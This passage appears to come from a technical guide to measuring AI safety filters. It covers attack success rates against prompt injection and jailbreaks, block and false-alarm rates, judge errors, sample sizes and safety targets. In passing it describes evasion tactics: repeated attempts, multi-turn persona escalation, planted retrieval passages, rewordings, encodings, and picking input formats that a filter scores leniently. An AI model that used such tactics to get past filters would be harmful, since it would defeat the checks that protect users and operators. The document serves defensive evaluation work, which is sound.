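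| Model | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% (100) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | almost 100% |

Repeated attempts raised every attack success rate several times over, but always by less than the formula predicts. If the attempts were independent, Opus 4.5 would have resisted all 100 only about 1% of the time. It did so 37% of the time, so some cases must be much harder for the attacker than others.

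A filter's apparent benefit also shrinks as attempts accumulate. If a filter cuts the chance of success per try from 10% to 1%, a one-attempt test shows a 90% reduction. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% without the filter and 63% with it. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of about a quarter.

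VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from 2026 and found that only Anthropic's gave prompt injection results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts.

#### Sending the same text again

The formula doesn't apply to a deterministic input filter that receives identical text each time, because the filter gives every copy the same score and so blocks all of them or none. If the text passes, resending it can still turn a failed attack into a successful one, because the model usually generates responses with some randomness. In the invented set, resending could raise ASR from 10% towards 40%, the share of attacks that pass the filter, but never above 40%.

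The attacker can get past that limit only by changing the text, which can change the score. An output filter, by contrast, reads a newly generated response each time, so it may miss one even if the attacker's message and the filter are unchanged.

#### More attempts, more false successes

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to err. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, then across 100 harmless responses it has a 63% chance of counting at least one as a successful attack.

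Schwinn and colleagues found this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks they tested but the lowest after they multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

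### The choice of attacks

Attackers who adapt to a filter generally succeed more often than tests with a fixed attack set suggest. Which fixed set is used can also change which system looks safest.

In the broadest recent comparison, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the network and security company Cisco tested 15 closed models from five developers. It sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies by rephrasing, taking on a persona or escalating gradually.

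Single-turn ASR ranged from 2% to 65% and multi-turn ASR from 8% to 88%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

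Gemini 3 Pro looks safer than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn test but far less safe in the multi-turn test. All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower attack success rates (ASRs) in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, so the multi-turn test isn't simply harder. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn ASR of Grok 4.1 Fast, which shows that ASR also depends on how a model is configured.

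The gap between the two columns has more than one possible cause. The tests used different collections of attacks, and the single-turn rate is a share of prompts, while the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, which averaged 4.8 per conversation. Conley and Chang favoured prompts known to succeed often, so neither column estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. They took the success labels from the existing test data without rechecking them.

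They tested the models without a product's filters or instructions, so these are undefended ASRs. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). A filter's effect on each column would depend on r, which could differ between single prompts and conversations.

An attack set can also contain requests that a model doesn't need to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the set's ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The study that introduced the set had reported ASRs above 80% for the political prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many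 of those successes may be answers that the policy allowed.

### How many attacks are enough?

An ASR from a small test can be far from the true rate by chance. For x successes in n independent attacks, the usual approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a = x/n

For 10 successes in 100 attacks, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 16%. The Wilson interval, which Dahal and Xiong use for individual rates, is more reliable for small samples and rates near zero. It gives 5.5% to 17.4% for the same data.

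In the Cisco study, single-turn rates had a margin of error of at most about 2 percentage points. The multi-turn test had about 466 attacks per model, so a rate of 12% has a margin of about 3 points. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, which are too close together to tell which model is safest. Results by topic are much less certain. Most combinations of model and topic had five attacks, so one more or one fewer success changes the rate by 20 points.

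The interval for r, the share of working attacks that the filter stops, is wider than the interval for ASR because r is based only on working attacks. In the invented set of 100 attacks, the filter stops 30 of the 40 working attacks, which gives a Wilson interval for r of 60% to 86%.

#### No successes at all

The usual approximation fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level:

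p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No success in 300 attacks is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an ASR of zero across 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate for scenarios of that kind could be as high as about 2.3%. This is good evidence of a low rate, but an agent that visits thousands of hostile pages could still fail many times.

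Repeats don't count as new attacks in this calculation. A tester who sends ten attacks thirty times each has made 300 attempts but tested only ten different attacks. If none ever works, a success rate of up to about 26% for attacks of that kind is still consistent with the results.

Attacks that share material are not fully independent. In one test of 100 questions, each group of ten shared a pool of planted passages, so Dahal and Xiong resampled whole groups to calculate intervals for paired comparisons. When an attack counted as a success if the false answer appeared, TrustRAG made no net difference to the number of successes, but the interval ran from 12 more to 13 fewer.

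None of these intervals accounts for a faulty judge or a badly chosen attack set. If either biases the measured rate, testing ten thousand more attacks chosen and judged the same way would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

### What the rate leaves out

ASR gives every success the same weight. Cisco's single-turn attacks succeeded most often when they asked for hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. A model that swears on request can have the same ASR as one that gives dangerous instructions. Separate rates for each kind of harm would show the difference, if the test has enough attacks of each kind.

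The attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the answer would be useful to the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to grade compliance, not accuracy, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it wouldn't run. This is a reasonable test of whether a model refuses, but it overstates what an attacker gains. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large share of supposed jailbreak successes turned out to be invented or useless instructions.

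An attack can also do damage without achieving its stated goal. The detectors in Dahal and Xiong's study stop the system from answering when the retrieved passages look suspicious. ASR falls because the attacker fails to spread the false answer, but the user gets no answer. Dahal and Xiong cite research on attackers who plant documents specifically to prevent answers.

Some defences make attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed. Many evaluations miss these because they report only the share of previously successful attacks that a defence stops. In the pairs that Dahal and Xiong checked by hand, TrustRAG stopped 16 attacks, but the model also endorsed the false answer in 6 cases where it had not done so without the defence. Unlike a filter that only blocks or passes text, a defence that changes what the model reads can cause such successes, so the tester has to count successes over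 the whole attack set again after adding it.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of ASR don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what the attacker wants, what the attacker is allowed to do, what counts as success, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and both tests measure them accurately. They liken a careless comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

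Their main example is a study in which a new jailbreak method had an ASR of 89% and an older one 31% on the same Llama 2 model. For the new method, the researchers sampled 392 responses per request, using 49 settings of the model, and picked the one that looked most harmful. For the older method, they sampled one response.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as they made the output more random. Repetition therefore explains much of the new method's apparent advantage. In another test, they sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

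The ASR measured for a single model can vary widely. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 2% for Cisco's single prompts, 11% for Cisco's multi-turn attacks, and 5%, 34% or 63% in the Gray Swan test, depending on the number of attempts. These figures don't contradict each other, but comparing the 2% with a 63% measured for another model under different conditions would not show which model is safer.

The objection is much weaker when one team tests a system with and without a filter, using the same attacks, number of attempts and judge. The judge's error rates may still differ between the filtered and unfiltered systems, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them for each system and each type of attack. Readers often can't check a published ASR themselves. Promptfoo, which keeps a database of more than 400 jailbreak papers, says that reproducing one often requires details that most papers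 leave out.

### Which of these problems affect the block rate?

Measuring the block rate doesn't require a judge, so a judge's errors don't affect it. Harmless items in the attack set can distort both rates. They lower the block rate, and they may raise the ASR when the model rightly answers them.

The choice of attacks matters as much for b. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the scores of the retrieved passages. With one planted passage per question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks. With five planted passages and the same cut-off, each caught none of the 96 successful attacks. The system retrieved five passages at a time, so planted passages could fill the whole selection, leaving no normal ones to compare them with.

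Sampling error affects the block rate b in the same way as it affects ASR, and the same intervals apply. A filter that blocks all 300 attacks in a test may still miss about 1% of similar attacks.

Repeated attempts affect b only if the attacker changes the text. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the rewordings of an attack, and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 rewordings gets past the filter is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Whether a rewording that gets through then succeeds depends on the model.

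## What does a stricter filter cost legitimate users?

A filter that blocks every input has a block rate of 100% and an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but it is useless because nobody can get an answer. Both rates are measured only on attacks, so a tester also needs the benign block rate f, the share of legitimate inputs that the filter blocks.

A filter that blocks nothing has b and f at zero, and one that blocks at random has b equal to f. As a real filter becomes stricter, both rates rise towards 100%. Plotting b against f at every setting gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUROC used in earlier sections is the area under it. A better filter blocks more attacks before it starts to block many legitimate inputs.

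### The useful end of the curve

Most of the curve covers settings that no developer would choose, such as those that block three in ten legitimate requests. Testers therefore often treat the benign block rate f as a constraint, fixing it at a low value such as 1% and reporting the share of attacks blocked at that setting.

A filter can do well on AUROC but badly under this constraint. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors on 47,611 inputs from four collections of attacks and harmless prompts. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, instructed to estimate the probability of an attack. Another was Jev, a commercial model trained to give probabilities for automatic decisions.

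| Detector | AUROC | Block rate at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 8.4% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest AUROC, but Jev blocks more attacks at the 1% setting. The two Prompt Guard models block about as many as random blocking would.

The best detector that Shire and Kim trained blocked 98.4% of attacks at the same f. They measured this on ordinary test inputs similar to its training data, whereas Lan and colleagues' collection was mostly instructions hidden in documents. A block rate "at 1%" therefore means little unless the tester also describes the attacks and the legitimate inputs.

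### When attacks are rare

Tests often contain about as many attacks as legitimate inputs, but real traffic is mostly legitimate. Even a filter that blocks only a small fraction f of legitimate inputs can therefore block more legitimate inputs than attacks.

Let v be the share of all inputs that are attacks. Out of N inputs, the filter blocks vbN attacks and (1 − v)fN legitimate inputs. The share of blocked inputs that are attacks, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

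vb / (vb + (1 − v)f)

Shire and Kim calculated this share for two detectors they had built from the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT.

| Legitimate inputs to attacks | DeBERTa detector | DistilBERT detector |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 99 to 1 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 999 to 1 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

Each detector has the same b and f in every row, so the formula and the first row are enough to calculate the lower rows. Among blocked inputs, the number of attacks per legitimate input is b/f × v/(1 − v). For DeBERTa in the first row, this ratio is 0.893/0.107, or 8.35, so b/f is about 75. With 999 legitimate inputs per attack, the ratio falls to 75/999, or 0.075, so attacks make up 7.0% of blocked inputs.

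Shire and Kim consider the last ratio realistic, though it will differ between products. At that ratio, a filter with an f of 1% has a precision of at most about 9%, even if it blocks every attack. f would have to be about 0.1% for half of the blocked inputs to be attacks.

How much low precision matters depends on what the product does when it blocks an input. A user who only has to rephrase a question loses a few seconds. But if the developer suspended the account behind every blocked input, a precision of 7% would mean suspending about 13 innocent users for each attacker.

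When Luo and colleagues tightened their filter in the test described earlier, it blocked 32 more attacks out of 100, and f rose by 5.4 percentage points. In 100,000 requests with 100 attacks among them, the stricter setting would block 32 more attacks and about 5,400 more legitimate requests, or about 170 legitimate requests for each additional attack blocked. But only 4 of the 32 attacks would have worked, so it would block about 1,350 more legitimate requests for each successful attack it prevented, eight times the figure for each blocked attack.

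### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The benign block rate is an average, and some users have far more of their requests blocked than others. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. Shire and Kim chose the 872 prompts by topic from public collections, without checking whether any detector flagged them.

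Vocabulary seems to be part of the cause. A simple keyword matcher flagged only 3.5% of attacks and almost no ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 22.9% of the full stress set, which includes 600 prompts written for it. Sentence form matters too. DeBERTa blocked 59.1% of the public prompts that told the model to adopt a role, imagine a situation or run something, compared with 24.7% of the other public prompts.

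Shire and Kim warn that these rates don't predict f for any particular product, because f depends on how common such language is among the product's users. A developer who knows what share of legitimate prompts contain it can calculate f from the two rates. If the share is 5%, f is 5% × 31.4% + 95% × 1.2%, or about 2.7%, and those prompts account for more than half of the false alarms. In a tool for security staff where the share is half, f would be about 16%.

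A less strict cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of cut-offs on DeBERTa, DistilBERT and a simpler model based on word counts, looking for one that blocked at most 10% of the 872 prompts and had an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the block rate, so it is high only if both are. No cut-off met both conditions in any of the five training runs. Keeping F1 at 0.95 meant blocking at least 22.6% of the 872 prompts with DeBERTa, 27.7% with DistilBERT and 24.1% with the word-count model, averaged over the runs.

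In one run, DeBERTa scored 32.1% of the prompts in the full stress set at 0.9 or higher and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower. The benign block rate therefore also has a plateau, with any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 blocking about a third of these prompts. ProtectAI's detector, which Shire and Kim did not train, blocked only 8.3% of the 872 prompts at its default cut-off but missed 14% of attacks.

### A stricter rule that works, and its price

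Making a filter stricter can greatly lower ASR if the filter gives intermediate scores to the attacks it misses. For example, *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard for AI agents, which act by calling software tools. The guard checks each call the agent proposes against the deployment's rules, such as a $500 limit on transfers, and rates it from 0 (pass) to 4 (block). Level 2 means someone should verify the call. In the main test, only level 4 stopped a call.

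That test had 535 attack episodes, in which a user's request led the agent towards a forbidden call, and 535 legitimate ones. An agent with no guard and no knowledge of the rules made a forbidden call in 98.5% of the attack episodes, so almost every additional attack a guard blocks would otherwise have succeeded. The guard was the open model Qwen3-14B, tested before and after training on examples generated for the purpose.

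| Guard | Blocks at | ASR | Benign block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | level 4 only | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Untrained | level 2 and above | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| Trained | level 4 only | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| Trained | level 2 and above | 2.99% | 12.52% |

With the untrained guard, the stricter rule stopped 88 more attacks and blocked 59 more legitimate episodes. This looks like a good tradeoff partly because half of the episodes were attacks. If one episode in 100 were an attack, the guard would block about 66 more legitimate episodes for each additional attack it stopped. In a second test, with 304 episodes from less familiar settings, the stricter rule lowered ASR from 17.11% to 4.61% but raised f from 1.97% to 18.42%. It stopped 19 more attacks but blocked 25 more legitimate episodes, even though the test had equal numbers of each.

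Training lowered ASR at level 4 but also raised f. Figures from the table suggest that greater strictness alone doesn't explain the drop in ASR. If a developer used the untrained guard and applied the stricter rule to a random 36% of tasks and the normal rule to the rest, f would match the trained guard's 7.5%, but ASR would be about 13.8%, compared with 8.2% for the trained guard.

Comparing two guards at one setting can mislead. Shang and colleagues trained a second guard in the same way, except that the simulated attacker could not add new strategies between rounds. With blocking at level 4 only, the second guard had a higher ASR than the first (10.84% against 8.22%) and a slightly lower f. With blocking from level 2, the two guards had the same f, and one fewer attack succeeded against the second. Shang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare systems at equal benign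 block rates.

For agents, f also depends on whether the tester counts calls or whole tasks. In another of their tests, tasks averaged about 15 calls, and a legitimate task counted as blocked after one false alarm. The trained guard blocked 12 of the 18 legitimate tasks. If its errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 7% per call would produce this result.

### Sending uncertain inputs to a reviewer

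A filter doesn't have to block everything it finds suspicious. It can pass inputs with low scores, block those with high scores and send the rest to a reviewer, who may be a person or a slower model. Legitimate users can then lose at either stage:

f = f₀ + d × f_R

Here f₀ is the share of legitimate inputs that the filter blocks by itself, d is the share it sends to the reviewer, and f_R is the share of those that the reviewer blocks. Users whose inputs go to review also wait longer. In Lan and colleagues' set-up, the Prompt Guard models took about 45 milliseconds per input, while the reviewer, GPT-5.5, took almost 4 seconds.

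Lan and colleagues measured how much review it would take to miss at most 1% of attacks. They sent inputs to GPT-5.5, starting with those whose scores were least certain, until the whole system met that target.

| First filter | Inputs sent to the reviewer | Legitimate inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 91.89% | 40.55% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 92.45% | 43.69% |
| Jev | 92.55% | 45.84% |

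The first filters needed so much help because reviewing uncertain inputs doesn't catch attacks that a filter confidently scores as harmless. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard missed at its default cut-off had an average score of 0.011.

Many of the reviewer's false alarms come from its very low cut-off, 0.0527, which Lan and colleagues chose to avoid missing attacks. On the 1,000 inputs they used to set the cut-off, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks but blocked 98.6% of the legitimate inputs. A cut-off of 0.5 would have blocked far fewer legitimate inputs, but in the main test GPT-5.5 still blocked 13.0% of them at that setting and missed 17.1% of attacks.

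Attacks made up 88.2% of the test inputs, and Lan and colleagues caution that such a mixture doesn't resemble ordinary traffic. With the larger Prompt Guard as first filter, about 3,860 inputs skipped review. Even if all of those were legitimate, 31% of the 5,630 legitimate inputs still went to the reviewer. In mostly legitimate traffic, the share sent to review could be far below the test's 92%, but it would still be about a third or more if the scores were distributed as in the test.

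Lan and colleagues read the 1% points off the finished results, so those points describe this test, and no one could have chosen them as settings in advance. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the differences of less than a percentage point between the filters may be due to chance.

### Setting a cut-off on legitimate traffic

A developer who has decided what benign block rate to allow needs only legitimate inputs to set the cut-off. To allow 1%, for example, the developer runs 1,000 legitimate inputs through the filter, sorts the scores and places the cut-off at the tenth-highest, so that the filter blocks ten of the inputs.

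Ten inputs give only a rough estimate, since the 95% Wilson interval for 10 in 1,000 runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. For a target of 0.1%, a developer needs 10,000 inputs to get ten. Inputs from a product's logs may also include unnoticed attacks. If five of the ten highest-scoring inputs are attacks, the true f is about 0.5%, and the filter is less strict than the developer intended.

The cut-off is also reliable only for traffic that resembles the sample used to set it. In tests by Biswas, ProtectAI's detector blocked a far larger share of clean documents than of the harmless prompts used to set its cut-off. Shire and Kim found similar differences between subjects. At a cut-off of 0.5, their DistilBERT detector blocked 0.2% of harmless medical texts, 1.0% of financial texts, 2.9% of code and 25.4% of legal texts. The legal figure varied a great deal between training runs, but the word-count model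 blocked almost the same share, 25.2%. The cut-off that was too strict for legal texts was also too lax for code, where DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks.

A prompt's format can matter as much as its subject in whether a filter blocks it. Shire and Kim took 333 harmless prompts from their stress set and put them into JSON, a format that software tools use to exchange data. DeBERTa blocked 72% of them. It blocked 92% when the prompts instead opened with text imitating a developer's instructions. A separate cut-off for each format might help, but Shire and Kim point out that attackers can often choose the format, so they could pick the one with the most lenient cut-off.

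A developer can watch for such changes after release without labelling anything. If the filter blocks 0.8% of all traffic and attacks are rare, f can't be much above 0.8%. A sudden rise in the blocked share means either attacks or false alarms have increased, and people can read a random sample of blocked inputs to find out which.

### One score for both rates

Comparing many filters is easier with a single number. Yang and colleagues proposed the geometric mean of the block rate and the share of legitimate inputs that pass:

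score = √(b × (1 − f))

A filter that blocks everything or nothing scores zero, and the score doesn't depend on how many attacks the test contains. However, very different filters can have the same score. A filter with b = 81% and f = 0% scores 90%, as does one with b = 100% and f = 19%. In 100,000 requests with 100 attacks, the first would miss 19 attacks, while the second would miss none but block about 19,000 legitimate requests.

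Yang and colleagues report the block rate and the combined score for four versions of their filter. Solving the formula for f gives the last column.

| Version | Block rate | Combined score | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% | 75.88% | 0.1% |
| With decoding of disguised text | 76.23% | 87.26% | 0.1% |
| With extra training | 92.31% | 95.64% | 0.9% |
| With both (DecipherGuard) | 94.05% | 96.44% | 1.1% |

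The DecipherGuard paper reports that the filter reduces false alarms, but its figures imply about 22 among the 2,000 safe prompts, compared with about 3 for Llama Guard alone. DecipherGuard may well be the better filter, since it catches far more attacks. The combined score doesn't show that decoding improved the block rate with no visible increase in false alarms, while nearly all the new false alarms came with the extra training.

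F1 has a different weakness. It changes with the share of attacks in the test, because precision does. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks filters by their average F1 on three collections of prompts. About 7% of the prompts in one collection are harmful, compared with 44% in another. A filter with b = 90% and f = 5% on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on the first and 0.92 on the second. (Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested, but describes the analysis as independent.)

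Artificial Analysis also plots b against the share of safe prompts that pass, because F1 doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. It recommends permissive filters for products such as creative tools, where false alarms drive users away, and restrictive ones for uses such as child safety, where one miss may be unacceptable.

A score based on costs at least makes explicit how much one type of error matters relative to the other. Lan and colleagues used illustrative costs of 1 for a blocked legitimate input, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. Their three systems cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input at the points where they missed 1% of attacks. Blocking everything would have cost only 0.12, because so few of the test inputs were legitimate. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, blocking everything would cost almost 1 per input, while having no filter would cost at most 0.1. Even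 with sensible costs, an absurd filter can therefore score best if the test has the wrong mix of attacks and legitimate inputs.

### Letting software choose the settings

Once a score exists, software can search for the settings that optimise it. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, did this for Mistral-7B, an open model, using the 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes. The score, for which lower was better, weighted the ASRs for malware requests and jailbreaks at 40% each, and harmful answers to benign requests and delay at 10% each. A standard optimiser found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time it took to test them all.

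This score does not count blocked legitimate requests. The benign term counts answers that a classifier labels as harmful, so if the classifier is accurate, a filter that refused everything would get a perfect result on all three safety terms. An optimiser would be likely to select such a filter if it were among the options.

Abdulkadir also used the same classifier as filter and judge, and warns that they share blind spots. In the "mild" mode, the filter replaced every response that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet the reported jailbreak ASR was still around 90%. If the judge also used a cut-off of 0.5, every response it counted as a successful attack must have been one of these refusals. The classifier may have scored them as harmful because it reads the prompt together with the response. The "strict" mode had a cut-off of 0.8, so it was less strict than the "mild" mode.

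A developer can avoid the first problem by measuring f on legitimate requests, discarding every setting that exceeds the permitted rate, and having the software search the rest for the lowest ASR. Abdulkadir suggests constraints of this kind for real products. The selected setting then needs testing on new inputs, because it may have scored best by chance. Abdulkadir's optimiser used only ten prompts of each type per trial, so a single response could change a rate by ten percentage points.

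## How is a safety target written with the two rates?

A developer who has capped the benign block rate f also needs a limit for attacks. This can be a minimum block rate b for the filter, a maximum attack success rate (ASR) a for the guarded system, or that maximum ASR combined with a minimum for r, the share of working attacks that the filter blocks.

### Three forms of target

A minimum b is a practical target because a developer can check it for every new version of an input filter without running a model or paying for a judge. If b drops from one check to the next on the same attack set, the filter must be the cause.

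But a minimum b can favour the worse of two filters. Suppose 30 attacks in a set of 100 work against the model.

| | Working attacks blocked (of 30) | Failing attacks blocked (of 70) | b | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 29 | 35 | 64% | 1% |
| Filter B | 20 | 70 | 90% | 10% |

A minimum b of 80% would reject filter A and accept filter B, which lets ten times as many attacks succeed.

A limit on the attack success rate a is closer to the harm the developer wants to prevent, because that rate counts attacks that reached their goal. It also lets the developer stop attacks by training the model, filtering or both. But a useless filter can meet the target, as WildGuard could have done in the image tests with the model that refused most requests by itself.

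A minimum r prevents this by requiring the filter to stop a stated share of the attacks that the model would have answered. Measuring r requires another run without the filter, and the result can be very uncertain if few attacks work. With an undefended ASR (a₀) of 1%, a set of 1,000 attacks contains only about ten working ones. Even if the filter stops all ten, its true r could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. A tester can get more working attacks by using a model without safety training, but those attacks may not work on the product's own model.

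For a finished product, the safest of the three choices is to set a maximum for a and a minimum for r. A minimum for b is still useful for quick checks of the filter between full tests.

### A target worked through

Suppose the bank from the first section sets a target for its assistant. At most 1% of single attempts from a named attack set may succeed, and the filter may block at most 0.5% of legitimate requests.

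If 30% of the attacks work without the filter, the formula a = a₀(1 − r) gives

r ≥ 1 − 0.01/0.30 = 96.7%

In a set of 1,000 attacks, 300 work against the model, and the filter may miss ten of them.

The bank then switches to a model on which 60% of the attacks work. If r stays at 96.7%, ASR rises to 60% × 3.3%, or 2%, and the assistant misses its target even though the filter is as good as before. But r may change too, because different attacks work on the new model, so the bank has to measure both a₀ and r again.

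| Undefended ASR, a₀ | Minimum r for an ASR of 1% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 98.3% |
| 100% | 99% |

A bank that expects to change models can use this table to choose its minimum r. An r of 98.3% is higher than necessary for the first model, but it is high enough for the second.

If the bank knows neither a₀ nor r, b must be at least 99%. Filter A in the earlier example meets the same ASR limit with a b of 64%.

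#### How many successes may the test show?

The bank runs 1,000 attacks against the guarded system and three succeed. The measured ASR is 0.3%, but the true rate could be higher, so the bank can calculate the rate at which three or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time. This one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.8%, which is below 1%, so the assistant passes. It would also pass with four successes, but not with five. Under the same rule for f, the filter can block at most four of 2,000 legitimate requests.

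Many good systems fail a rule this strict. If the assistant's true ASR is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 44% chance of passing a test with 1,000 attacks. With 10,000 attacks, it would almost always pass. The bank should choose the number of attacks beforehand and should not keep repeating the test until it gets the result it wants, because repetition makes a pass by chance more likely. A system with a true ASR of exactly 1% has about a 3% chance of passing one test, but about a 25% chance of passing at least one of ten.

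Errors by the judge matter a lot at such low rates. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. In random samples of 100 responses from each of two well-defended models, it wrongly counted no responses as successes for one model and two for the other. Two in 100 would push a perfectly safe system over the bank's limit, so a person should read every response that the judge counts as a success. This takes little time because there are so few.

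Successful attacks that the judge misses are harder to deal with. If the bank's judge detects only 76.4% of them, the upper bound of 0.8% rises to slightly more than 1%, and the assistant no longer passes. The bank therefore has to estimate the judge's recall before the test and include it in the calculation.

#### Attempts and legitimate requests

Because attackers can retry, a target for a product with persistent attackers should state a number of attempts.

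Some public results already use this form. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If a developer's target is 1% within 15 attempts, even Gemini 4 Argon would need a filter, assuming the developer faces similar attacks.

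The limit on f also depends on which requests count as legitimate. This is difficult in cybersecurity, where the same request can come from an attacker or from someone hired to find weaknesses. A post by Anthropic about the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 divides such requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which they should also block for now, although Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work every day.
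- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known bugs, which the filters should allow.

Penetration testers would count their blocked requests as false alarms, but Anthropic counts them as correct blocks. A single limit on f could be read either way. Separate limits for benign requests and for each kind of dual-use request would show how often the target allows professionals to be blocked.

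### When the block rate levels off below its target

Suppose the bank has set a minimum b of 99%, but its filter's b levels off at 85%, as in the earlier invented sweep. A stricter setting would push f above the bank's limit. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The bank has already capped its false alarms, so it has to find another way to reach 99%.

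The bank should first run the 150 attacks that passed the filter against the model. If two of them succeed, ASR is 0.2%, with an upper bound of about 0.6%. The assistant then meets the ASR limit, and the shortfall in block rate does no harm as long as the bank keeps this model. If 30 succeed, ASR is 3%, which exceeds the limit.

The next step is to relabel a sample of the passed and blocked attacks, as described earlier, and report the results before and after any correction. This work is better done before the test. For half of their 360 harmful requests, Timm and colleagues had two outside experts judge whether each was technically viable, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could reword it to sound benign without changing its substance. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other subjects, which suggests that some requests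 would remain debatable however carefully the bank chose them.

If the attacks are real and work, another filter may catch them. Timm and colleagues recommend combining filters on inputs and outputs with monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal activations. They also advise developers to make filters handle common encodings and consider the whole conversation, since an attacker can spread a request over several messages. The existing and new filters together must stay within the same limit on f, so if the existing filter blocks 0.4% of legitimate requests, the new one may block only another 0.1%.

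The bank could also keep the filter and change the model. If r stays at 90%, a model that lowers a₀ from 30% to 10% lowers ASR from 3% to 1%.

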